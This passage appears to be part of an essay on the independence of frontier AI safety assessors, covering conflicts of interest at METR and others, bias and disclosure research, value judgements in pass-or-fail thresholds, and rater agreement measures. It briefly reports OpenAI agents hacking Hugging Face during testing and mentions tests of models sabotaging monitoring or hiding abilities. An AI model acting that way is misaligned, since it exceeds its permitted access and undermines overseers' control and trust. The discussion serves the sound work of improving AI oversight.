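A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues, or resent them, and may have to assess their own earlier work. To prevent the last problem, the SEC bars anyone who moves from a client to its audit firm from taking part in, or influencing, an audit of any period in which they worked for the client. Medical and scientific journals use a longer look-back period. According to Bak-Coleman, PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred within the 48 months before submission.

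AEF-1's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, so it misses past ties. Bak-Coleman gives examples. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce evaluation that included GPT-4o.

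A job that an assessor hopes to get can compromise their independence more than one they have left. A US criminal statute bars federal officials, including nuclear inspectors, from working on matters that affect the finances of a company with which they are negotiating employment. Senior bank examiners also face a cooling-off period. If they spent at least two of their last twelve months in the post on one bank, they may not take paid work from it for a year after leaving. Those who break the rule can be fined and temporarily banned from the industry.

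One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job, according to METR's own disclosures, cited by Bak-Coleman. Bak-Coleman notes that the checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. That answer was correct but unhelpful, because the question was too narrow to cover job talks. METR deserves credit for reporting the talks, but the rule for federal officials would have required the evaluator to leave the assessment or end the talks.

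Credit ratings offer some evidence that such talks can affect judgement. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts who later joined a company they rated had given it higher ratings than other agencies did, but had not inflated their ratings of other companies. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2020) found that investment banks were more likely to hire the more accurate analysts, so the prospect of a job can also encourage good work. Banning assessors from ever joining a developer would remove that incentive along with the temptation to favour a future employer. Barring them from assessing a company while they are discussing a job with it would keep most of the incentive.

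### Family, friends and long contact

Rules on family ties usually list the relationships and roles they cover. Under the SEC's rule, a firm is not independent if a team member's spouse, parent, child or sibling has an accounting role at the client or oversees its financial reporting, for example as a director. In an AI audit, the equivalent roles would include directors, executives, and staff responsible for the models or safeguards under assessment.

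There is no list for friendships comparable to those for shareholdings and jobs, so most codes rely on what a sensible outsider would think. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's version, under which staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good question, but METR's own staff answer it, and they belong to the social circle that the outsider would worry about.

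An assessor who has shared an office with a developer's engineers for months will understand their systems better but may also become reluctant to embarrass them, even if they began as strangers. Accounting firms must replace the lead partner on a US public company's audit after five years and keep that partner off the audit for another five. The NRC normally limits its resident inspectors, who work full-time at a nuclear plant, to seven years at one site.

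AI assessments have so far been much shorter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-day visit to OpenAI and a pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal monitoring. The paper recommends continuous assessment in future, which would make familiarity a more serious problem. It also mentions contractual cooling-off periods, but to stop evaluators from taking a developer's secrets elsewhere. A clause written for that purpose might bar an evaluator from joining a rival but not from joining the developer they had just assessed.

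Relationships can influence an assessment well before five years have passed. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR acknowledges that its relationships with the companies affected some of its choices. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and each choice may have been reasonable, but they all made the report gentler on the companies.

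Some evidence from financial auditing supports rotation. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that Chinese auditors required more corrections to company accounts in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A departing partner has reason to fix problems before a successor reads the files. For AI, rotating every few years could be too slow, since a developer may replace its main models several times in one year. Changing the lead every year while other members stay on would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole team.

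### The dispute over METR's ties

In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing, and outside researchers investigated. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August. On 9 September, Christiano (2026) announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he was joining the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. Curi (2026) later reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Christiano.

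Christiano worked at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR emerged. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), his new committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model. A harsh report on OpenAI's safeguards would now be partly a criticism of the committee's work.

A METR spokesperson told Curi that METR takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The point about funding is relevant to other criticisms but does not address a marriage. The point about timing is better, because under a rule like the SEC's, the appointment would disqualify his spouse from later assessments of OpenAI but would not by itself count against work finished before it. The spokesperson did not say when OpenAI first approached Christiano,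 and a good rule would cover approaches as well as appointments. It is also unclear which way the tie would bias anyone, since Christiano wrote in his statement that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

Critics also object to the number of ties. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Gyges adds that Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, used to head the grantmaker that funded METR's parent organisation, and that several prominent METR employees used to work for the same grantmaker. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and that the accountant's managers should have no such history with the client's managers either. Many of the ties between Anthropic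 and METR are through the effective altruism movement, which critics also fault for its views.

METR's defenders answer that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluate their models. This argument is strong for former employees, who have the experience an assessor needs, but weak for spouses and people in job talks, because neither a marriage nor a pending offer adds expertise. By Gyges's account, METR had about 35 employees in September, so keeping one of them away from one developer would be inconvenient but manageable.

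### Can people set an interest aside?

Even conscientious professionals may fail to recognise a conflict of interest and correct for it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied this in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*. Participants read identical information about a company for sale and took the part of the buyer, the seller, or an auditor for one of them. They gave a public valuation and then a private one, with a reward for accuracy. Their private valuations also favoured their own side, which suggests that they believed them and were not just pretending in public.

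In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) describe this research and report that sellers' auditors gave private estimates that were on average 30% higher than those of buyers' auditors. They also describe a study in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounting cases after imagining that either the company or an outside investor had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company were about 30% more likely to find that its accounts complied with the rules.

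If the bias is unconscious, penalties will deter it less than they deter deliberate softening, because people who believe their own report don't expect to be caught. But the experiments asked individuals for quick judgements in invented cases, whereas real auditors work in teams and others review what they write. *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (King, 2002) found that belonging to a group with strong norms could neutralise the bias. That supports giving METR's staff some benefit of the doubt, although a group's norms will help less if its members share them with the people they are assessing.

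### Does disclosure help?

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment on disclosure. Student "estimators" guessed the value of coins in a jar that they saw briefly from a distance, using suggestions from "advisers" who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed high. The researchers disclosed the second incentive to only some of the estimators.

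Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimator did not know about the conflict and about $24 when the estimator did. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by nearly $3 more, which was less than the extra $4 in the suggestion. They also earned less than estimators who did not know. The researchers proposed that some advisers exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount their advice, while others felt free to give biased advice because the estimator had been warned.

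Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found similar effects in later experiments, published in 2011 as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein gave advisers a chance to avoid a conflict of interest, and most of those who knew they would have to disclose it avoided it. A duty to disclose talks about a new job could likewise persuade an evaluator to postpone them, but it can do little about existing ties such as a marriage or a past job.

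These experiments put strangers together for a single session, with no reputation at stake. METR publishes repeatedly to an audience that includes hostile experts, so it has much more to lose from exaggeration than the participants did. The results still give reason not to assume that declaring a conflict resolves it.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Measure | What it prevents | Cost in expertise | How people can evade it |
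|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from the field's audits | Work by anyone with a listed tie | High; it removes many former employees | An unlisted adviser does the work, or a relative outside the rule holds the shares |
| Recusal from one developer | Judging a spouse's employer or one's own past work | Low, unless the person is the only specialist | The person advises colleagues informally |
| Cooling-off | A quick reward in the form of a job | Moderate; knowledge of AI systems dates fast | The parties agree on a job now and start it later |
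| Rotation | Loyalty built by long contact | Moderate; newcomers must learn the systems | A close colleague takes over the role |
| Disclosure | Hidden ties | Almost none | People answer a narrow question literally |

Exclusion seems justified for staff who hold direct equity in the audited company, at least if they decide the audit's conclusions, but too strict for those who only used to work there. Recusal suits close family ties and job talks. Where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many recent employees, Brundage and colleagues sensibly propose letting them work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task but not lead the audit. The SEC bars former employees from auditing periods when they worked for the client, and a similar rule would usefully keep them from assessing models or safeguards they helped to build.

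Most of these rules could be made operational, because the developer has its own records of the ties they cover. Its share register lists direct holdings, its payroll lists former employees, and its recruiters know whom they have approached. An outside accountant could compare those records with the assessor's declarations and require the assessor to replace anyone with an undeclared tie. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review METR's conflicts of interest, which would be a reasonable start.

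No register lists friendships, and asking staff to declare every friend would be intrusive and easy to evade. Recruiting evaluators from other social circles would probably help more. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, asks developers to admit several evaluation organisations and to let them report how their conclusions differ. If one of those organisations recruited mainly from outside the AI safety community, its staff would have fewer friends to protect, though they would need longer to understand what they were evaluating.

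## The assessor's values and the level of evidence required

An assessor with no shares in the developer, no hope of a job there and no friends on its staff still has to decide how much evidence is enough. Tests only sample a model's behaviour. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a typical example, in which a developer infers that a new version of a language model is safe because people have used two earlier versions safely for more than a year and the new one does at least as well on the same safety benchmarks. The inference may be reasonable, but it depends on how well the benchmarks represent the conditions the model will meet, and past results can't guarantee future behaviour. The assessor eventually has to stop testing and give a verdict, and when they stop depends partly on whether they fear passing an unsafe model more than failing a safe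 one.

### The argument from inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that scientists must make value judgments because their work requires them to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner did not rely on the more usual arguments that values affect which topics researchers choose and that scientists have ordinary human prejudices, since critics could answer that the choice of topic comes before the science starts and that good scientists keep their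 prejudices in check.

Rudner also asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not insisted on being surer. An assessor of a frontier AI model could face much the same question.

Heather Douglas extended the argument from the final verdict to the steps before it. Her example, from 2000, was research on whether dioxins cause cancer. As Betz (2013) recounts in *In defence of the value free ideal*, the researchers had to set a level of statistical significance, interpret ambiguous data, and choose between a model that assumes a safe level of exposure and one that doesn't. Wrongly blaming dioxins would lead regulators to shut down useful businesses, while wrongly clearing them would leave the public exposed. AI assessors make similar choices when they decide whether an ambiguous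 log counts as attempted sabotage, or how many attempts to give a model at a dangerous task. An assessor can lean towards caution or leniency at each of these steps without stating a threshold.

Betz points out that Rudner's argument has a gap, because a scientist facing an open choice could roll a die and so rely on no particular values. Nobody would want an assessor to settle a doubtful case about a dangerous model that way. Douglas's version closes the gap by arguing that people act on what scientists tell them, so scientists are responsible for the foreseeable results of their errors and ought to take them into account.

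### Two assessors with the same estimate

A short calculation shows how far values alone can separate two verdicts. Let q be the probability that releasing a model leads to severe harm. Passing the model costs q × C_missed hazard on average, and objecting to it costs (1 − q) × C_false alarm. An assessor who wants to minimise the expected cost should therefore object when

q > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_missed hazard).

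Suppose two assessors study the same evidence and both estimate q at 3%. The first thinks a missed hazard is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, and she passes the model. The second thinks it is 100 times as bad, so his threshold is 1/101, or about 1%, and he objects.

| Weight of a missed hazard relative to a false alarm | Object above | Verdict at 3% |
|---|---|---|
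| 1 | 50% | Pass |
| 10 | 9.1% | Pass |
| 32 | 3.03% | Pass, just |
| 100 | 1.0% | Object |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Object |

Anyone who saw only the two verdicts might suspect that one assessor was incompetent or that the developer had bribed the other. Further testing could lead them to the same verdict, but only if it moved the estimate below about 1%, where both would pass the model, or above about 9%, where both would object. Between those figures, the result depends on which assessor is chosen.

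Some disagreements that seem to be about values are about facts. The formula assumes that an objection prevents the harm, but a rival might soon release a similar model anyway. If an objection would prevent the harm only 30% of the time, the second assessor's expected benefit from objecting falls from 0.03 × 100 = 3 to 0.9, on a scale where a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm from a false alarm is 0.97, so he should now pass the model, although his values haven't changed. The formula also doesn't specify whose losses count. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer and its would-be customers, while a missed hazard may hurt people who never used the product.

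### Can assessors avoid the value judgement?

Richard Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, but argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should therefore stop accepting hypotheses and report probabilities instead. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The evidence may be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not for inoculating children, so a laboratory that only declares the batch safe or unsafe will give either the doctor or the vet the wrong answer. Always using the stricter standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. If the laboratory instead tells both of them the probability that the batch is safe, each can weigh the consequences for their own patients.

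Reporting a probability works well when several people will use an assessment for different purposes. Given a 3% estimate, a regulator could block public release but allow a supervised trial. Somebody still has to apply a threshold to get a pass or a fail, and Jeffrey's advice is in effect that the scientist should not be the one to do it. That is an improvement if whoever does it instead has a better claim to decide on the public's behalf.

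Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, so the same question arises about that number. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept such hypotheses either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. It matters a great deal for AI because there is no settled method for deriving such a number. An assessor who could have justified 1% or 8% equally well may, without noticing, pick the figure that leads to the verdict they prefer.

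In his 1960 reply to Rudner, Isaac Levi defended scientists' acceptance of hypotheses by distinguishing accepting a hypothesis from acting on it. Audi (1982) examines this reply in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*. Applying the distinction to Rudner's drug, Audi says that a scientist might accept that the drug is not toxic and still oppose its general use until it has been tested further. Levi added that scientists who commit themselves to the standards of scientific inference do not need to make further value judgements when applying those standards.

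The distinction between accepting and acting is of little use to an auditor, because passing a model is an action with consequences. The appeal to shared standards is more promising, because an auditor who follows a rule such as "fail any model that completes more than two of these 50 tasks" doesn't need to weigh the consequences of a wrong verdict. But whoever wrote the rule had to weigh them, and Levi left open whether the standards of inference set the same minimum probability for every investigator.

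Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* describes a rule from Levi's 1967 book that uses an "index of boldness", b, between 0 and 1, for how much risk of error an investigator will accept to get an informative answer. An investigator choosing among k possible answers rejects any answer whose probability is below b/k. With two answers, "severe harm" and "no severe harm", an investigator who puts severe harm at 3% rejects it only if b is above 0.06. One with b = 0.1 would conclude that the model will not cause severe harm, and one with b = 0.04 would suspend judgement. Levi regarded boldness as a scientific value rather than an ethical one. Even if he was right, two investigators can follow his rule faithfully and reach different conclusions. An audit would also need to decide whether suspended judgement counts as a pass or a fail, which raises an ethical question even if the choice of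 b does not.

Betz recommends hedging. He argues that scientists who advise governments don't have to assert anything doubtful, because they can weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. His model is the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Its guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process scientists barely understand to a variable for which they can give a full probability distribution, and suggests a suitable kind of statement for each. Douglas had objected that scientists must still judge whether a statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that this judgment also depends on the consequences of error. Betz replies that some hedged claims are about as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic.

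Betz seems right about sentences such as "in 200 hours of trying, we did not get the model to disable its monitoring". An assessor can write that without serious risk of error, but it doesn't settle whether the model passes. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, which responds to Betz, makes a similar point about climate science, where hedged findings still need translating for the people who use them. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues more generally that, for practical reasons, advisers cannot avoid value judgements. Hedges also leave room for bias, since an assessor can choose among several true ones and the developer will prefer some to others.

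Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, agree that hedging does not make science free of values, but they see merit in Betz's appeal to political principles in its favour. Betz's principle is that legitimate institutions, not a handful of experts, should set collective goals in a democracy. This seems the best point in all three replies. A pass-or-fail audit needs a threshold, but someone other than the assessor can choose it.

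### The charge against effective altruists

In September 2026 the values of AI assessors became a political issue in the United States. Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence and reason to do the most good they can, and some of its members have taken up AI safety as a major cause. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said groups linked to the movement belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it calls the censorship industry, criticized the assessors directly in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). It described an emerging class of "ostensibly neutral experts" and complained that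 METR's chief executive had advocated open borders.

Views on immigration have no obvious bearing on whether a model can sabotage its monitoring, so that complaint can be set aside. The belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic is relevant, but it is a factual belief that evidence can support or undermine. It is also widespread. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. It describes the attacks as culture-war rhetoric that opponents of regulation use to discredit worries about AI before those worries lead to legislation.

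The charge is more serious when it concerns how much weight assessors give to a missed hazard. Some effective altruists are "longtermists", who think that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. Someone who counts the loss of all future generations might easily consider a missed catastrophe 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Their threshold for objecting to a model would then be a risk of about 0.01%, and no existing test could show that a model's risk was lower than that. An assessor who applied this threshold consistently would object to almost every frontier model. Many people outside the movement would also set a very low threshold for human extinction, but a field that recruits heavily from one movement may well have stricter thresholds than the public would choose.

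METR doesn't always object, since it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low in July. But that doesn't show whether METR's staff demand more evidence than other people would, because nobody knows what threshold they applied.

Bak-Coleman has almost the opposite worry. He dismisses claims that AI is about to destroy humanity as the work of cranks, but his main complaint is that the same wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund the charities that support the assessors. He asks how the public would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the assessors depended on a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". An assessor could be both too pessimistic about AI in general and too lenient with the company it knows best.

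### Assessors who think like the developer

An assessor who shares the developer's commercial outlook also brings values to the audit, although critics complain about this less. Someone who has spent twenty years releasing software on schedule has seen few disasters and many launches delayed by worries that came to nothing. They may sincerely consider a missed hazard only five times as bad as a false alarm, which puts their threshold at about 17%. Even if they owned no shares in the developer, they would pass a model that both assessors in the worked example would reject.

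The same outlook can also affect what assessors measure. Curi reports that parts of today's evaluation systems grew out of efforts to market new models, such as by their scores in coding and mathematics. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told her that many evaluations don't measure how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary, and called this a "performance-only view of the world". Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so Syphard has some interest in criticizing other people's tests. His complaint is still plausible, because an assessor who sees a model mainly as a product will naturally check first whether it works.

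Officials have criticised one set of values much more loudly than the other. Curi mentions alternatives including existing commercial evaluators and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Both would still give the public assessors with values, mostly replacing people who fear missed hazards with people more used to worrying about delay.

### Ways to make values checkable

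Rudner thought that objectivity required scientists to be precise about their value judgements and to stop pretending that they make none. An audit could follow this advice by requiring assessors to state the weights they used. If an assessor writes down an estimate of 3% and a ratio of 10 to 1, anybody can work out that the verdict should be a pass, and an accreditation body could reject a report whose verdict didn't follow from its own numbers. The rule therefore passes the four-part test for an operational criterion. It doesn't matter much whether the assessor sincerely believes in the ratio, because the stated one determines the verdict. However, an assessor who wants to fail the model can still keep the respectable ratio and raise the estimate from 3% to 10%.

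Separating the estimate from the verdict makes it harder to adjust the estimate to reach a preferred verdict. One team could sign and date its estimate before learning the threshold, and a regulator or another outside body could then apply the threshold and sign the verdict. The signatures and dates are easy to check. The team might still guess roughly where the threshold lay, but it couldn't confidently aim just above or below it. This follows Jeffrey's division of labour. The published report could also give the ratio at which the verdict would change, which for an estimate of 3% is about 32 to 1. If the team thought the true figure could lie between 1% and 8%, that ratio would run from 99 to 1 down to about 11 to 1, and readers would see how little the evidence had settled.

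Someone other than the assessor should also fix the threshold before testing starts, so that the assessor can't move it after seeing the results and the developer can't argue that a bad score was within tolerance. The requirement fully passes the four-part test when it applies to something countable, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. It works less well for the probability of a catastrophe, because checkers can confirm what threshold was set but not whether the estimated probability is correct.

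The body that sets the threshold will also have values. A government is the natural candidate in a democracy, but it may favour its own industry, and the present US government has mostly preferred to let companies regulate themselves. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at a federal AI safety centre, formally an independent division of the Commerce Department, have been reporting informally to the White House. A public threshold from such a government would still be better than a hidden one, because voters and legislators could see it and object.

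A panel with mixed views is another way to avoid relying on one person's values. Suppose three members all estimate the risk at 3% but weigh a missed hazard 10, 20 and 100 times as heavily as a false alarm. Two of them would pass the model. If a member with a weight of 50 replaces the one with a weight of 20, two of the three would object. Whoever chooses the members can therefore determine the verdict, and no register lists people's weights. A rule could require members to state their weights before they see the evidence, and require the panel to include weights above and below some published figure. Compliance would be checkable, but a candidate who wanted a seat could state whichever weight the panel still needed.

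### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes adversarial collaboration as a method in which scientists who disagree design decisive tests together. The method is attractive for audits because each side has a reason to look for flaws in the other's favourite test.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute studied disagreement about AI risk among 22 people, 11 sceptical and 11 concerned. The study followed a forecasting tournament the year before, in which domain experts and generalist forecasters had disagreed widely about the main risks to humanity. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be resolved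 by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 167, far more than the values differ in the worked example. At 20%, an assessor should object even if a missed hazard is only five times as bad as a false alarm. At 0.12%, an assessor should pass the model unless the ratio exceeds about 830 to 1. The forecasts concerned all AI over most of a century, so nobody should use them as the risk of one release. But they do suggest that two honest assessors might disagree about the facts even more than about how bad each error is. If so, publishing these ratios would explain only part of their disagreement.

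The study was small, and a later paper by the same researchers in *Risk Analysis* described it as exploring the limits of the method. Bak-Coleman lists the institute among the research groups that effective altruists fund, so a determined sceptic could distrust the organisers too, although giving the two camps equal numbers offers some protection. The method would probably work better on narrower questions. Two assessors who disagree about whether a model hides its abilities could agree in advance on an experiment, write down what each expects it to show, and publish both predictions with the result. An accreditation body could check that they had done this but could not make either of them change their mind, so the collaboration would improve the evidence but would not replace the threshold.

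### Should beliefs disqualify an assessor?

A rule excluding effective altruists from assessment, which some critics would prefer, would be hard to apply because the movement has no clear boundary and people can stop using the label. Scribner notes that reporters have found deep ties between the movement and Anthropic's early staff and funders, but that neither the company's chief executive nor its president has identified as an effective altruist.

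A test of belief would itself be biased, because whoever wrote it would have to decide which views were too extreme for an assessor to hold, and that decision would largely determine the verdicts. If the test barred anyone who weighed a missed hazard more than 30 times as heavily as a false alarm, only assessors with thresholds above 3% would remain, and all of them would pass the model in the worked example, however carefully they assessed it. If it instead barred anyone with a ratio below 50, all the remaining assessors would fail the model. A test that excluded people for thinking that AI poses at least a moderate risk to humanity would disqualify most of the American public, judging by the *Politico* poll.

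Assessors probably lean towards concern as a group, since people who think a danger is negligible rarely spend their careers studying it. Recruiting more widely would correct that without asking anyone to give up a belief. An assessor with a strict outlook can still usefully work on the estimate, where colleagues can challenge the reasoning, as long as someone else has already set the threshold.

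## Raters, experts and AI models that supply the judgements

An outside body may set the threshold for a verdict, but the figure an assessor compares with it depends on many smaller judgements. Before an assessor can report that a model gave harmful answers to 4% of dangerous requests, someone must read each answer and decide whether it was harmful. The people who do this seldom sign the report, and rules about the assessor's fees and shareholdings may not cover them.

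### Who recruits, pays and instructs them

| Source of the judgement | Usual recruiter and payer | Who gives the instructions | Interest or bias that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who label outputs | A labelling company hired by the developer or assessor | The company's client | Finishing quickly and giving the label the client expects |
| Experts who estimate risk | The assessor, or a developer surveying its own staff | Whoever writes the questions | Shares, consulting work, research grants, reputation |
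| Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave and grade the severity of what they find | The developer, a contractor or a bounty scheme | Usually the developer | Staff may prefer mild grades; bounty hunters gain from severe ones |
| AI models used as graders | The assessor, who pays the model's maker | The assessor, on top of the maker's training | No wages or career, but possibly a bias from training |

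Paying raters per answer can affect how they label. At 20 cents per answer, a rater who spends 30 seconds on each earns $24 an hour, while one who spends two minutes earns $6. Subtle harms take longer to find, so raters earn more if they pass anything that looks polite and fluent.

If a developer tells raters to call an answer harmful only when it contains a complete recipe for a weapon, raters who follow the rule carefully may still pass answers that supply the hardest step. Labelling companies often check raters against items with known answers and drop those who miss too many. This catches careless work, but if the developer wrote the known answers, it also removes raters who apply a stricter standard than the developer's.

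Experts can benefit from either a high or a low estimate of risk. A biologist who advises a developer may gain from a low estimate, while one whose laboratory studies AI-assisted weapons may find grants easier to win after a high one. For red-teamers, the simplest safeguard is to have somebody else grade the severity of what they find, because a bounty hunter who earns $500 for a moderate flaw and $5,000 for a severe one has an incentive to overstate severity.

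### Measuring agreement

Assessors commonly defend their labels by showing that raters agreed. Raw agreement is a poor guide when most outputs are safe, since two people who called nearly everything safe without reading it would also agree most of the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure that allows for this. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which two raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

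Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 answers, and each calls 100 harmful and 900 safe. By chance, both would say "safe" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and "harmful" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 82%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. They agree that 850 answers are safe and 50 are harmful, and disagree about the other 100, so they agree on only a third of the 150 answers that at least one of them called harmful.

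Kappa corrects raw agreement for chance, so it can be higher where raw agreement is lower. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), two language researchers compared 400 pairs of AI answers and chose the better answer in each or declared a tie. They agreed on 66.5% of the pairs, and kappa was 0.48, which implies that they would have agreed on about 35% by chance.

Anyone with the labels can check whether kappa meets a minimum of, say, 0.6, but an assessor could reach that minimum by changing the sample. If each rater called half the answers harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The rule would therefore need to specify how the assessor draws the sample. Agreement can also vary with the model under test. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated the harmfulness of several models' outputs.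 Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that handles more than two raters, was 0.82 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.53 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. A minimum of 0.6 would have accepted the raters' work on GPT-4o but rejected their work on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

High agreement also doesn't show that the raters are right. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, but both raters hope for more work from the developer and report only the 100 most blatant. They agree on every answer, so kappa is 1, but they have missed half the harmful answers. They needn't be lying, since the experiments on auditors with conflicts of interest suggest that people can come to believe the conclusion that benefits them.

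### What raters' backgrounds change

Raters with no stake in the developer can still differ systematically. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports how people from different groups rated AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. Asked how harmful the images were to them, women averaged 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters averaged 1.2 and White raters 0.77. Age made almost no difference.

These gaps shrank when the question was about harm to other people rather than to the raters themselves. Every group gave higher scores to that question, and the gap fell from 0.23 to 0.09 between women and men and from 0.43 to 0.20 between Black and White raters. *Just a strange pic* (2025), another study of image ratings, also found higher scores for harm to others. An assessor who wanted a low harm score could therefore recruit mostly White men and ask only about harm to the raters themselves, without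 telling anyone what to answer.

*DisaBench* (2026) tested language models for harms to disabled people. The four raters who assessed its prompts ranked the categories of harm in nearly the same order but used the scale differently, with their median ratings ranging from 2 to 4. Each gave the highest ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability. Someone who has lived with a harm may recognise it where others don't, so it would be a mistake to exclude these raters by treating their experience as a conflict of interest.

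When raters labelled the models' responses as harmful or safe, their agreement was low, with an average kappa of 0.31. Where they agreed, they labelled 17.5% of responses harmful. A fifth rater then labelled 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe, which raised the overall harm rate to 23.6%. These figures suggest that the overall rate would have been roughly 13% if the adjudicator had called every disputed response safe, and roughly 40% if they had called every one harmful. The party that appoints the adjudicator can therefore influence the result more than the party that recruits the raters.

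### How many judges a panel is worth

Assessors often add judges so that individual errors cancel out. This works only if the errors are different. If each judge's errors have variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation ρ, the average of n judges has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n. The average of m fully independent judges would have a variance of σ² / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

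m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

| Judges | Effective number if ρ = 0.1 | Effective number if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 |

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, a panel of any size provides no more information than two independent judges would. Ten experts who trained in the same laboratories and read the same papers may well be closer to the right-hand column than to the middle one.

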